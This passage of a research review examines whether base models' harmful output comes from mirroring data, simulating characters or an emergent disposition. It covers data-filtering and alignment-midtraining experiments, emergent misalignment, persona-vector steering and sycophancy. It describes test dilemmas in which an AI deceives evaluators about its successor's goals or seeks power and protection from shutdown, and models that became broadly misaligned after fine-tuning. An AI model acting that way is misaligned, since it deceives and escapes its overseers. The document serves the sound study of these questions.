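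*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five small sizes of Pythia. The runs used the same data and differed only in their starting weights and in how documents were shuffled into batches. On multiple-choice science questions, agreement between runs settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. Runs that differ this much on school science will also differ on threats and insults, so disagreement about harmful text favours a disposition only if it exceeds the ordinary amount. Agreement doesn't rule out a disposition, since the training objective or the architecture might produce the same tendency in every run.

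**A change of data.** When a tendency persists after the text that taught it is removed from the training data, it may be a disposition or a habit that is fading slowly. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were hard to change with further training and drifted back towards habits from pretraining. One control is to remove a harmless habit, such as British spelling, from the data at the same time and compare how quickly the two fade. If threats and British spellings decline at the same pace, slow fading is enough to explain why both persisted.

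### Villains, neutral speakers and kind ones

A hypothetical base model continues stories for three kinds of speaker. Between two checkpoints, the training corpus stays the same, but the share of harmful lines the model writes changes in one of two ways.

| Speaker | Earlier checkpoint | Later, with sharper simulation | Later, with a common rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villain | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Neutral | 10% | 10% | 25% |
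| Kind | 2% | 1% | 15% |
| Average | 24% | 28.7% | 36.7% |
| Gap between villain and kind | 58 points | 74 points | 55 points |

Average harmfulness rises in both cases, so a tester who reported only the average would learn nothing about the cause.

In the version with sharper simulation, the odds of a harmful line double for the villain, roughly halve for the kind speaker and stay the same for the neutral one. Either better character portrayal or better mirroring would produce this pattern. According to research that van der Wal and colleagues review, models rely mainly on word frequency early in training and only gradually come to use context. A model that mirrors its data should therefore produce harmful lines at similar rates for all three speakers at first, then at increasingly different rates as it learns. A widening gap counts against a disposition as the source of the change, but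 it doesn't favour simulation over mirroring.

The emergent disposition account predicts the rise across all three speakers, and the exact numbers help narrow down what kind of disposition it could be. A standing bias that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor fits badly. Tripling the odds takes the neutral speaker from 10% to 25%, but it would take the villain to 82% and the kind speaker to only 6%. A tendency that overrides whoever is speaking in 15% of completions would give 66% for the villain, 23.5% for the neutral speaker and 16.7% for the kind speaker, which is much closer. The model has not simply become worse at telling the speakers apart, because that would have lowered the villain's rate towards the average.

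Mirroring could still explain the rise even though the corpus hasn't changed. Kind characters in the training stories may say harmful lines 15% of the time, and the earlier checkpoint may have underestimated that rate. The tester needs reference rates, either from searching the corpus or from asking people to continue the same openings. If people give the kind speaker a harmful line 2% of the time, the rise to 15% departs from both the data and the character.

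A wider gap between characters can also be misleading. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four assistants answer a 30-item questionnaire about morality as each of 100 personas, ten times each, before and after training on insecure code. They measured how far the personas' average answers differed and how closely one persona's repeated answers agreed. After the training, differences between personas grew by 70% on average, but repeatability fell by 75%. The models' answers had moved to the extremes of the scale and become less consistent, so the larger differences were not a sign of better simulation. Most of the loss in repeatability seems to come from fine-tuning in general, since training on secure code also reduced it by 60%. Still, a test of sharper simulation should check that each character gives similar answers when asked the same question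 twice.

The sharper pattern takes many completions to detect. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 independent completions at each checkpoint, while telling 2% from 15% takes about 70. A small study could therefore detect a common rise in the kind speaker's rate but miss a drop.

### How far one result carries

Suppose a developer removes a large amount of cruel text from the corpus and harmful output falls. Mirroring made this likely, say with a probability of 0.8. Simulation made it fairly likely (0.6), because cruel characters went out with the text, though others remained. The emergent disposition account made it unlikely (0.2). If the three accounts were equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule divides each likelihood by their sum:

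- Distribution mirroring: 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.50
- Persona simulation: 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375
- Emergent disposition: 0.2 / 1.6 = 0.125

The emergent disposition account loses most of its probability, while mirroring is ahead of simulation by only four to three. Repeating the experiment would do little to separate these two, because it would take eleven independent successes to favour mirroring by twenty to one, and repetitions that share a corpus or a test wouldn't be independent.

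A better-chosen experiment shifts the probabilities more. Suppose the developer next adds pure descriptions of a gentle character, and that character's harmful output falls. If this result had a probability of 0.8 under simulation and 0.2 under each of the other two accounts, the probability of simulation would rise from 0.375 to 0.71, while mirroring would drop to 0.24 and the emergent disposition account to 0.06.

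These likelihoods are judgments, so each account's defenders should write theirs down before the experiment. If defenders of simulation had assigned 0.8 to the first result, that result would not have distinguished simulation from mirroring. The calculation also treats the accounts as mutually exclusive, but one network could mirror its data in recipes, simulate characters in novels and have a slight bias throughout. In that case, the probabilities make sense only for a specific question, such as which account explains most of the harmful text in stories.

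### What else changes between checkpoints

An early checkpoint may produce little harmful text simply because little of its text is coherent. If 20% of completions are coherent at one checkpoint and 80% at the next, and a tenth of the coherent ones are harmful at both, the overall rate of harmful completions rises from 2% to 8% with no change in what the model tends to say. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) discards incoherent completions for this reason. The paper looks for persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil. Adding one to the activations shifts that trait in the output. The method can't find a vector until the model can write passable text in character, so the paper treats its dates for when the vectors emerge as upper limits.

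They also replaced instructions with third-person descriptions, because base models haven't learned to follow a system prompt. The model receives the description "Alex operates with intent to cause harm" and then continues a situation involving Alex. Huang and Cai instead screened for understanding, admitting a checkpoint only if it could usually tell clearly wrong acts from acceptable ones in a set of 102 stories. Both screens are necessary, but they prevent a study from testing the earliest part of training.

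The instructions and chat transcripts in late training data introduce a new character as well as new text frequencies. Marks and colleagues expect the effect to grow as text about each generation of assistants enters the corpora of later models. The style of machine-written text may also matter. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that text on a relevant topic was not enough to induce emergent misalignment, and that response structure or machine-written phrasing also played an important part.

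Anyone who adds synthetic documents about AI needs a comparison corpus with the same number of synthetic documents on a neutral subject. Tice and colleagues partly meet this need by training one model on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems and another on synthetic documents about badly behaved ones, but their unfiltered baseline had neither kind.

**Multiple-choice formats.** Picking a harmful option is different from writing harmful text, and small base models must first learn the multiple-choice format. Tice and colleagues therefore added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions during midtraining. They also averaged over eight prompt formats, covering both orders of the answers. This cancels out a preference for the first option, but confusion can still affect the score. A model that always picks the first option will choose the harmful action half the time, so a score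 near 50% may mean that the model didn't understand the question. Averaging also doesn't guarantee that a prompt map is meaningful. For the final 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, Huang and Cai found that maps from the two answer orders had almost nothing in common (a reliability of 0.09), although two wordings of the user's opinion produced nearly the same map (0.98).

**Judge models.** Most studies use another language model to label the output, and its errors are largest, relative to the true rate, where harm is rare. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful lines and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A kind speaker with a true rate of 2% will appear to have one of 6.7%, and if the true rate halves, the measured rate drops only to 5.9%. Testers can correct for this when they know the judge's error rates:

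true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

A judge model may make more mistakes on the clumsy prose of an early checkpoint than on later text, so researchers would have to estimate its error rates separately for each stage. Moskvoretskii's team compared their judge's scores with human ratings and repeated the scoring with a second model from a different developer.

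Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which changes the model even if the data stays the same. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) describes runs in which this reduction took up the last 20% of the tokens and lowered the loss by itself, more so in larger models. Midtraining often changes the learning rate and several other things at once. In the study by Tice and colleagues, it reset the learning rate, lengthened the context from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens and introduced better data. If harmful output jumps at that point, any of these three changes could be responsible.

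An experiment in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) separates the effect of the learning rate schedule from the effect of further training. It trains SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, for 2,000 more steps from the same late checkpoint in two ways. One run keeps the learning rate flat, and the other lowers it to zero over the second thousand steps. The experiment was meant to measure how sensitive the model was to small changes in its weights, but the same design would work for harmful text. The paper warns that 2,000 steps, which took more than 50 hours on four processors, were probably too few, and that training on a substitute data mix may have affected the results.

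**Single runs.** Two of the ten runs at PolyPythias' largest size, 410 million parameters, were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in the loss. A researcher with only one of those runs could not have known it was an outlier. Researchers often have only one run because training is expensive. *Pythia* (2023) estimates that 25 runs of its models with different random seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars in computing. Error bars in checkpoint studies can hide the problem because they usually cover a different kind of uncertainty. Huang and Cai state that theirs describe variation between test items, not between training runs.

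Fine-tuning has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to write insecure code and checkpointed every five steps. Broad misalignment appeared only for some combinations of model and seed, and usually after the model had nearly mastered the task. A study with one seed and two checkpoints could easily have missed the misalignment, or missed that it came late.

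### A protocol for telling the accounts apart

None of these precautions is difficult on its own, but an experiment has to combine them. One workable design is to train a few base models on a common corpus and then split each run into branches.

1. **Train at least three seeds on a corpus with known contents.** The corpus should exclude chat transcripts, and the learning rate should stay flat after the warm-up. Save checkpoints densely early on and around every later change.
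2. **Set reference rates before testing.** Have people continue the openings for villains, neutral speakers and kind ones, and search the corpus for how often harm follows similar text. Each account's defenders then write down the results they expect, with probabilities.
3. **Cross the speaker with topic and genre.** Every speaker should appear in a thriller, a recipe and a forum thread, and some prompts should combine a speaker and a topic that never meet in the corpus. Write the prompts in the third person, without the label "assistant".
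4. **Branch every seed late in training.** One branch continues on the same data. A second has less harmful text. A third adds pure descriptions of one character, and a fourth adds equally many synthetic documents on a neutral subject. All four follow the same schedule, in two versions, with and without a falling learning rate.
5. **Admit only checkpoints that understand the stories**, and report coherence separately from harm.
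6. **Score free text with two judge models and a human sample**, and estimate the judges' errors at each stage. Multiple-choice questions can supplement this, with the answers in both orders.
7. **Report the harm rate for each speaker, the map over prompts and the repeatability of each character**, with error bars that cover seeds as well as prompts.
8. **Intervene on the activations.** Measuring how strongly a persona vector is active shows only a correlation, an objection that *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* raises against earlier work on character. Adding the vector, subtracting it and adding a random direction of the same size shows whether it changes the output.

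Branching reduces the compute needed. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor for AI training, for each full run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, so four separate corpora with three seeds each would take about 240,000 hours. Three shared runs with short branches would take little more than a quarter of that. However, a tendency formed early, on the common corpus, will be present in every branch. This is a disadvantage for testing mirroring, because a late change of data may be too small to shift the frequencies set by earlier data, but it helps when looking for a disposition, which should survive such a change.

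The mirroring account gains support if the branch with less harmful text becomes milder in the topics that lost the most harmful text, and equally so for every speaker. The simulation account gains support if the described character changes across all topics, the other characters stay the same, and the neutral documents have no such effect. To support an emergent disposition, the kind speakers would have to keep producing harmful text well above the human reference rate in every genre, at both learning rates, and for longer than a harmless habit takes to fade. If this happened in only one of the three seeds, it would be a finding about that network and weak support for any general claim about pretraining.

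## What happens when the training data is changed

The most direct way to test the three accounts is to train the same network on different text. Tice and colleagues did this with base models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and the four main versions differed only in their training text about AI systems. The team wanted to know whether the web's many stories, articles and research papers about dangerous machines teach a model that an AI is supposed to be dangerous. They call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

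### Four corpora and one test

The team trained the first model on the unfiltered corpus. For the second, they used a keyword filter to remove any page containing a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "large language models", and any page that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the team replaced by repeating other documents. They preferred removing harmless pages to missing ones about hostile machines, so the filter also removed a lot of neutral writing about software and science.

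The other two models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus the synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Other language models wrote these documents to match 2,671 of the test questions. For each question, there were about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation misbehaves and about as many in which it behaves well. One of the two models was trained on the documents showing misbehavior and the other on those showing good behavior.

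To measure each base model's alignment prior, the team told it that it was an AI and gave it dilemmas with two options. In one dilemma, the AI is designing its successor. It can give the successor the developers' goals, or give it the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The misaligned option always offers something useful for many purposes, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks that option. The held-out questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

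| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

### Reading the numbers under each account

Some of the unfiltered model's misaligned choices were probably due to confusion. Its 45% score is close to the 50% expected from a model that doesn't understand the questions, and it was more influenced by the position of the options than the other models were. The score could also reflect web pages in which machines misbehave (mirroring), the poor reputation of AI characters (simulation) or a pull towards power (the emergent disposition account), but it is weaker evidence for any of these than it seems.

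Confusion can't explain the filtered model's scores, because it would have moved them toward 50%, and they moved away. The same model's answers to a separate personality questionnaire did move closer to chance, as expected of a model that knows little about AI systems. On the dilemmas, it evidently relied on something other than that knowledge. The mirroring explanation is that it drew on the remaining text about people in similar positions, most of whom don't deceive their employers. The simulation explanation is that it played a character no longer influenced by the reputation of fictional machines. A disposition that came from training itself should have survived the filter, so the drop is evidence against that explanation, although a defender could point to the remaining 22%.

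The results from the models with added documents seem to support mirroring in part and simulation in part. Misaligned documents raised the score by six points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the others, as if the model had learned only what happens in those stories. Aligned documents lowered the scores on both sets of questions by more than 30 points, as if the model had learned what sort of character an AI is and applied that to new situations.

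However, frequencies alone can't explain both changes. Suppose the model's score equals the share of relevant documents in which the AI misbehaves, and that this share was 45% at the start. Raising it to 51% would take new misaligned documents equal to about 12% of the old total, while lowering it to 9% would take new aligned documents equal to four times that total. The team added nearly equal numbers of each kind, so an aligned document would have to count for more than 30 misaligned ones.

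The documents about misaligned AI had little effect on the answers. A defender of the simulation explanation could say this is because they describe other machines, the kind found in cautionary tales, while the prompt asks about an AI assistant. But if that were the reason, adding such documents should have little effect at any stage of training, which is false.

The emergent disposition account easily explains why the misaligned documents left the score on held-out questions at 40%, since it expects a tendency to persist when the training data changes. But the aligned documents lowered the score from 40% to 6%, so most of it depended on what the model had read about AI systems. If a tendency overrode the speaker in 15% of completions, the score could not fall below 15%. A smaller tendency could still exist, or one that this test doesn't detect. The test also uses only one persona, so it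 can't show whether a bias affects every character.

### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also trained some models on the synthetic documents only near the end of training. Some were trained on about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining, the last 9% of base-model training. Others finished midtraining without them and were then trained on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. These models share their pretraining with the unfiltered model, so they can be compared with it more cleanly than the models trained on the documents throughout.

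| Synthetic documents | When added | Base model, matching questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Misaligned AI | Final billion tokens | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
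| Aligned AI | Midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Aligned AI | Final billion tokens | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Misaligned documents added late in training did affect answers to the held-out questions, raising the score from 40% to 60% or 68%. So the division in which misaligned text is mirrored and aligned text changes a character holds only for the models trained on the documents throughout. The late results also rule out the idea that the documents about misbehaving machines didn't apply to the assistant.

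The learning rate partly explains why the late documents had a stronger effect. Web pretraining ended with a learning rate of 0.000012, and both later stages restarted it at a peak of 0.000225, almost 19 times higher, before lowering it to zero. The late documents therefore changed the weights a good deal, and little or no training followed that could change them back. The documents also made up half of the mix in the final billion tokens, instead of 1%. Such a mix should produce a large change if the model mirrors its data, but also if it simulates characters, because it is reading a great deal about one character.

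Neither account explains why the model trained on misaligned documents throughout scored 51% for misalignment, while the one trained on them only in midtraining scored 67%. Both models had the same number of these documents in midtraining, and the first had ten times that number earlier in its training. The team has no clear explanation. The gap might be partly chance, since the two models come from different pretraining runs and there was only one run of each kind. Long exposure might also teach a network to keep such documents separate from its representation of the assistant.

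### What survives post-training

The team then gave every model the same post-training, about 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference optimisation. The gap between the unfiltered model and the one given aligned documents throughout training narrowed from 36 points to 22. With a system prompt calling the model helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model scored 34% and the other scored 9%.

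Adding aligned documents only in midtraining gives the full benefit in base models, but some of it is lost after post-training. The post-trained model keeps about half of the improvement without a system prompt and about four fifths with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt. Adding the documents in the final billion tokens worked better, preserving about nine tenths of the improvement even without the prompt.

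Post-training also made some models worse. The rate for the model trained on aligned documents throughout rose from 9% to 13%, and the rate for the midtraining version rose from 6% to 24%. Tice and colleagues think the safety conversations were a poor match for the test, because the conversations mostly concern toxic content and dangerous requests from users, while the test's dilemmas concern deception and power.

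To test whether the finished models would return to their earlier behavior, the researchers trained them on another 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions. The scores stayed roughly the same as after post-training. This is some evidence against a hidden tendency that further training would uncover, but the extra training was harmless, so there was no particular reason to expect it to uncover one.

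Training on documents about aligned AI did not reliably protect models from emergent misalignment. When the team fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports, all of them became broadly misaligned. One model that had been trained on documents about aligned AI throughout its training recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. If the documents had given the model a good character, a modest amount of contrary training data could replace it.

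### How far the effect reaches

The held-out questions are closer to the training documents than their name suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets from texts about the same risks. In the published examples, the misaligned option often contains an excuse beginning with "since", and the aligned option often mentions a drawback after "even though" or "even if". If the synthetic documents share this phrasing, a model could do well on new questions by learning which wording goes with which kind of AI. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time as a harmless assistant and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. This shows that the questions are clear to a strong model, but not that a small base model's choice of letter predicts what it would write freely or do with access to a computer.

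Experiments with fiction by Tice's team suggest that training documents work better when they resemble the test questions. The team rewrote public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the hero a kind and steadfast AI companion. They also made 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a newly invented token. Both kinds of story did much worse than the documents written to match the questions. This is discouraging for the proposal by Marks and colleagues to supply better fictional role models. The team notes that most of a novel is plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story set on the Mississippi to a situation in a data centre.

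A model trained on the second set of stories did better than the unfiltered model when told that it was the invented being. But its training corpus was also filtered, and filtering alone improves the score, so this comparison doesn't show that the stories helped. The model might still have learned a new character with its own alignment prior.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same synthetic documents on a much more heavily trained model. The company took a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents, another on as many misaligned ones and a third on neither. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, without any safety training. On the original dilemmas, the model trained on aligned documents behaved best and the one trained on misaligned documents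 worst, as expected, though the gaps were smaller. On conversations less like the documents, this order mostly disappeared. Models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the model trained on neither, and on one test the misaligned documents helped more. On tasks where the models acted as agents, all three averaged about the same.

If the misaligned documents had taught these models that an AI is a schemer, one would expect the scheming to appear in conversation. OpenAI suggests instead that both kinds of document make the subject of misbehaviour more salient, which helps the model learn good conduct in later training. This explanation differs from persona selection and gives less support to the idea that documents install a character. However, it applies to the finished models, and the reasoning training may have erased a difference that existed in the base models.

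Another test separates descriptions of a behaviour from demonstrations of it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships under a charter of seven clauses. They trained base models on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned them on examples that used only five of the clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in a 110-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. When the team replaced worked examples of those two clauses with descriptions of clerks who followed them, the gain shrank in both models. Descriptions alone should have almost no effect if the mirroring account is right, and a clear effect if the simulation account is right. The result falls between these predictions.

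The same experiment shows that a small amount of other evidence can outweigh the documents. The team fine-tuned the larger model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect, in which identical fine-tuning led to different values depending on the documents a model was trained on first. But when Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the cheaper crew, compliance with the charter fell to 13%.

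The paper presents this as a weakness of the method, which it is for a developer, but it is roughly what the arithmetic of persona simulation predicts. An example that fits both characters gives no evidence about which one is acting, so the other 98% carried no information. Suppose a thrifty clerk picks the cheap crew 95% of the time and a charter-follower picks it 5% of the time. Each of the 164 examples multiplies the odds that the thrifty clerk is acting by 19, and ten of them multiply those odds by about six trillion.

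The model kept reciting and endorsing the charter in conversation about as often as before, which the arithmetic doesn't predict. If fine-tuning had replaced one character with another, the model's stated principles should have changed along with its choices. Fine-tuning may instead have changed only how the model handles this task, or made it simulate a clerk who endorses the charter but doesn't follow it.

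Documents can also affect what a model learns from bad examples. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents saying that AIs misbehave only in a specially marked research setting. They then trained the model to give risky advice in that setting. Outside the setting, it gave misaligned answers on other subjects 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that had the same markings in its prompts but hadn't been trained on the documents. This fits simulation, because the documents explain the bad advice as staged. However, prompts that resembled the training prompts brought the behaviour back without the marking, as one would expect if similar wording matters too. The benefit also didn't carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters.

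### More toxic data, and toxicity that is easier to remove

A base model can produce harmful text more often while the harm becomes easier to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models on each mix. They then used Perspective API to score the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, one of them Gehman's.

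Raw toxicity rose as the share of 4chan text in the training data increased to 20%. At 10%, the average score on Gehman's prompts was 46 out of 100, compared with 31 for the model trained only on clean text. The researchers changed the data while keeping the network and the clean text fixed, unlike in the comparison of OPT with GPT-3. Mirroring and simulation both predict the rise, since 4chan text gives a model abusive words to mirror and abusive people to simulate.

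Li's team then examined how the networks represent toxicity. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of each attention head (a small unit that passes information between tokens) to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. With 25% 4chan data, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate on average, but more heads yielded very accurate classifiers, and those are the heads that matter for steering.

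A toy experiment suggests why. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features share a direction. The team trained tiny networks with four dimensions on 12 kinds of sequence and made some kinds rare. The rare kinds overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as their share of the data grew. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may also overlap with unrelated features, so subtracting it would damage the model's other writing.

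The scores on the second collection, ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts target minorities, show the difference this makes.

| Treatment | Toxicity score, clean data | Toxicity score, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Weak steering of the 4chan model produced less toxic text than strong steering of the clean model, and it harmed predictions of ordinary text less (a loss of 2.65 against 2.88). Strong steering brought the 4chan model's score to 2.6 but raised its loss considerably, to 3.23. The 4chan data helped steering most when it made up 10% of the training data, and helped less at higher shares. It helped supervised fine-tuning very little.

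How much toxic text a model writes is separate from how well it represents toxicity. The first depends on how probable the model makes an insult in a given context, and the second on whether it can tell an insult from other text. A model could in principle recognise abuse perfectly and hardly ever write any. This complicates the case for filtering, because removing toxic pages should make a base model milder before any further training, but may leave later training with a weaker representation of toxicity to build on.

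The classifiers were trained on statements labelled toxic or harmless, with no information about who was speaking, so the direction they found could track offensive wording, hostile intent or a type of author. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the 4chan models represent abusive people. It also doesn't show that the same trade-off holds for deception or the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues cite the result as a possible reason why their model trained on misaligned documents throughout ended up better behaved after post-training than the untouched one, at 27% against 35%. The models trained on such documents only late did worse, at 45% and 46%. If exposure to bad examples does make bad behaviour easier to train away, the exposure may have to come early.

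## What series of checkpoints have shown

Comparing models trained on different corpora shows which text matters, but not when a tendency forms. Testing checkpoints from a single training run can show that, and two studies from 2026 do so in detail. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed the internal directions for four character traits through pretraining, mostly measuring what a model can write. Huang and Cai followed a behaviour, yielding to a user, and measured what the model does write.

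### Extracting a trait from a base model

The four traits are evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. For each one, Moskvoretskii's team wrote five pairs of opposite character descriptions. In one pair, the first description says Alex takes satisfaction in the pain he causes, and the second says he looks for ways to keep people safe. The team gave the base version of Olmo 3 7B a description and one of 20 neutral openings to continue, such as one in which Alex finds a neighbour's lost wallet. A judge model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 on how well it showed the intended character and on coherence, and the team kept only those that scored above 50 on both.

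They then record the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to, and average it over the tokens of each continuation. The persona vector at a given layer is the difference between two means:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the mean over continuations written after the evil descriptions, and h̄⁻ is the mean over those written after the kind ones. To steer the model, the team adds a scaled copy of v to the residual stream h at that layer while the model writes:

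h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

The factor μ is the typical length of h in the steered model, so c is the size of the push as a fraction of that length. In Olmo, c was 0.5 for every trait except humour, where it was 0.3. The scaling matters because typical lengths change a great deal during training, especially early on, so a push of fixed size could overwhelm one checkpoint and barely affect another.

Steering a network this strongly might change its output whatever the direction. To check, the team steered with random directions of the same size, and with vectors they built after shuffling the labels "evil" and "kind". Neither changed the trait scores much, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger.

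### When the directions appear

The team tested 17 checkpoints, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, with most of them near the start. Working vectors appeared at about 0.22% of training, or roughly 13 billion tokens. In an example from 21 billion tokens, the model continues a story in which Alex has to deal with business competitors. Without steering, it writes that he would produce things nobody else could, while with the evil vector, it has him conclude that he must kill the competitors.

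The evil vector had its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, nearly as soon as the method could find it, while humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil is simple and common online, whereas humour takes skill that the model was still learning. The difference in skill probably explains more than the difference in frequency, because jokes are not rare online and the team did not count either kind of text in the corpus. If frequency were the main reason, the result would favour mirroring.

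The directions also kept turning, mostly early in pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to their final versions, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. That is an angle of about 73 degrees, which is large, although two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost exactly perpendicular.

Even so, vectors from the first 100 billion tokens of training could steer the finished base model and the assistants built from it. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the effect of the impoliteness vector, and preference optimisation reduced the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors. The team concludes that post-training adjusts how strongly a trait appears but doesn't create it. That is a fair reading for these four traits, but it can't be a general result, because a search that starts from directions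 in the base model will miss any that post-training creates.

Apertus 8B gave similar results, with some differences and limits. Vectors from its earliest public checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens (1.4% of training), already worked, so the replication can't show when they formed. Humour was easier to steer in Apertus than in Olmo. Evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained Apertus model, so the lasting influence of early vectors is least certain for evil, the trait most relevant to harmful text.

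### Why a direction is not a tendency

If we describe the model as a mixture of personas, a persona vector is evidence about what the model would write for a cruel character, but it gives very little evidence about how likely the model is to produce such a character when nothing in the text suggests one.

The finished Olmo base model can portray a cruel Alex, but it rarely does so unprompted. Without steering, its continuations of neutral openings about Alex had an average evil score of 1.5 out of 100. Steering raised that average only to about 13, and to about 23 when the text was a dialogue. When a description set up Alex's character, 72% of the pairs of evil and kind continuations passed the filter.

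The curves over training plot the gain from steering after subtracting the unsteered score, so a slow rise in unprompted cruelty could not appear in them as a rise. The share of continuations that pass the filter is closer to a measure of ordinary behaviour, and it generally rose during pretraining. This rise is expected under persona simulation when the text makes the speaker clear, but a model that mirrors its data would also get better at following a description.

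Comparing three kinds of text helps separate the two accounts. The team extracted an evil vector from each of character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The three vectors had similarities below 0.5, so there is no single direction for an evil character, but each vector also worked on the other kinds of text. The vector from stories raised the evil score in dialogues by 25.5 points, more than the 18.8 points from the dialogues' own vector. A network that had learned only how often cruelty follows text of a given genre shouldn't show this transfer between genres. Persona simulation explains the transfer well, but so does a direction for cruel wording, since cruel characters use similar words in every genre.

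The low unsteered score makes a strong general tendency towards malice unlikely. It doesn't rule out a slight one, because the team didn't collect human continuations of the same openings, and those might score above or below 1.5.

### Measuring how much a model yields

Huang and Cai tested behaviour directly at 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints belong to 30 lineages, each a path from a base model to a released one. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, as in the peanut cookie example. Otherwise, checkpoints would have given different first answers, and any change in how often they backed down could have come from those differences.

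They read the model's probabilities for the words "wrong" and "acceptable" at the point where the second verdict begins. This removes sampling noise and makes each test cheap. If F is the average probability that the second verdict reverses the first, they define capitulation to an opinion as

S = F(opposing opinion) − F(idle remark)

Deference measures whether the verdict follows the user's words, whichever verdict came first. Huang and Cai define it through the probability of "wrong", but their formula is equivalent to

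δ = ½ · [F(opposing opinion) − F(supporting opinion)]

If a model reverses 90% of its verdicts when the user disagrees, 10% when the user agrees and 30% after an idle remark, its capitulation is 0.6 and its deference is 0.4. Deference can't exceed 0.5, so the Olmo 3 7B base model's 0.42 is close to the maximum. A bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?", doesn't include a verdict, so Huang and Cai use it to measure capitulation only.

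### Three histories of yielding

In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation to an opinion rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of midtraining. Those steps cover about 4 billion tokens of a mix that includes instruction data.

| Average probability of a reversal | End of first pretraining stage | After 2,000 midtraining steps |
|---|---|---|
| After an opposing opinion | 0.70 | 0.91 |
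| After an idle remark | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Capitulation (the difference) | 0.24 | 0.59 |

About three fifths of the increase came from the model reversing its verdict more often under pressure, and the rest came from it keeping its verdict more often when the user applied no pressure. This looks like the model was learning how conversations work.

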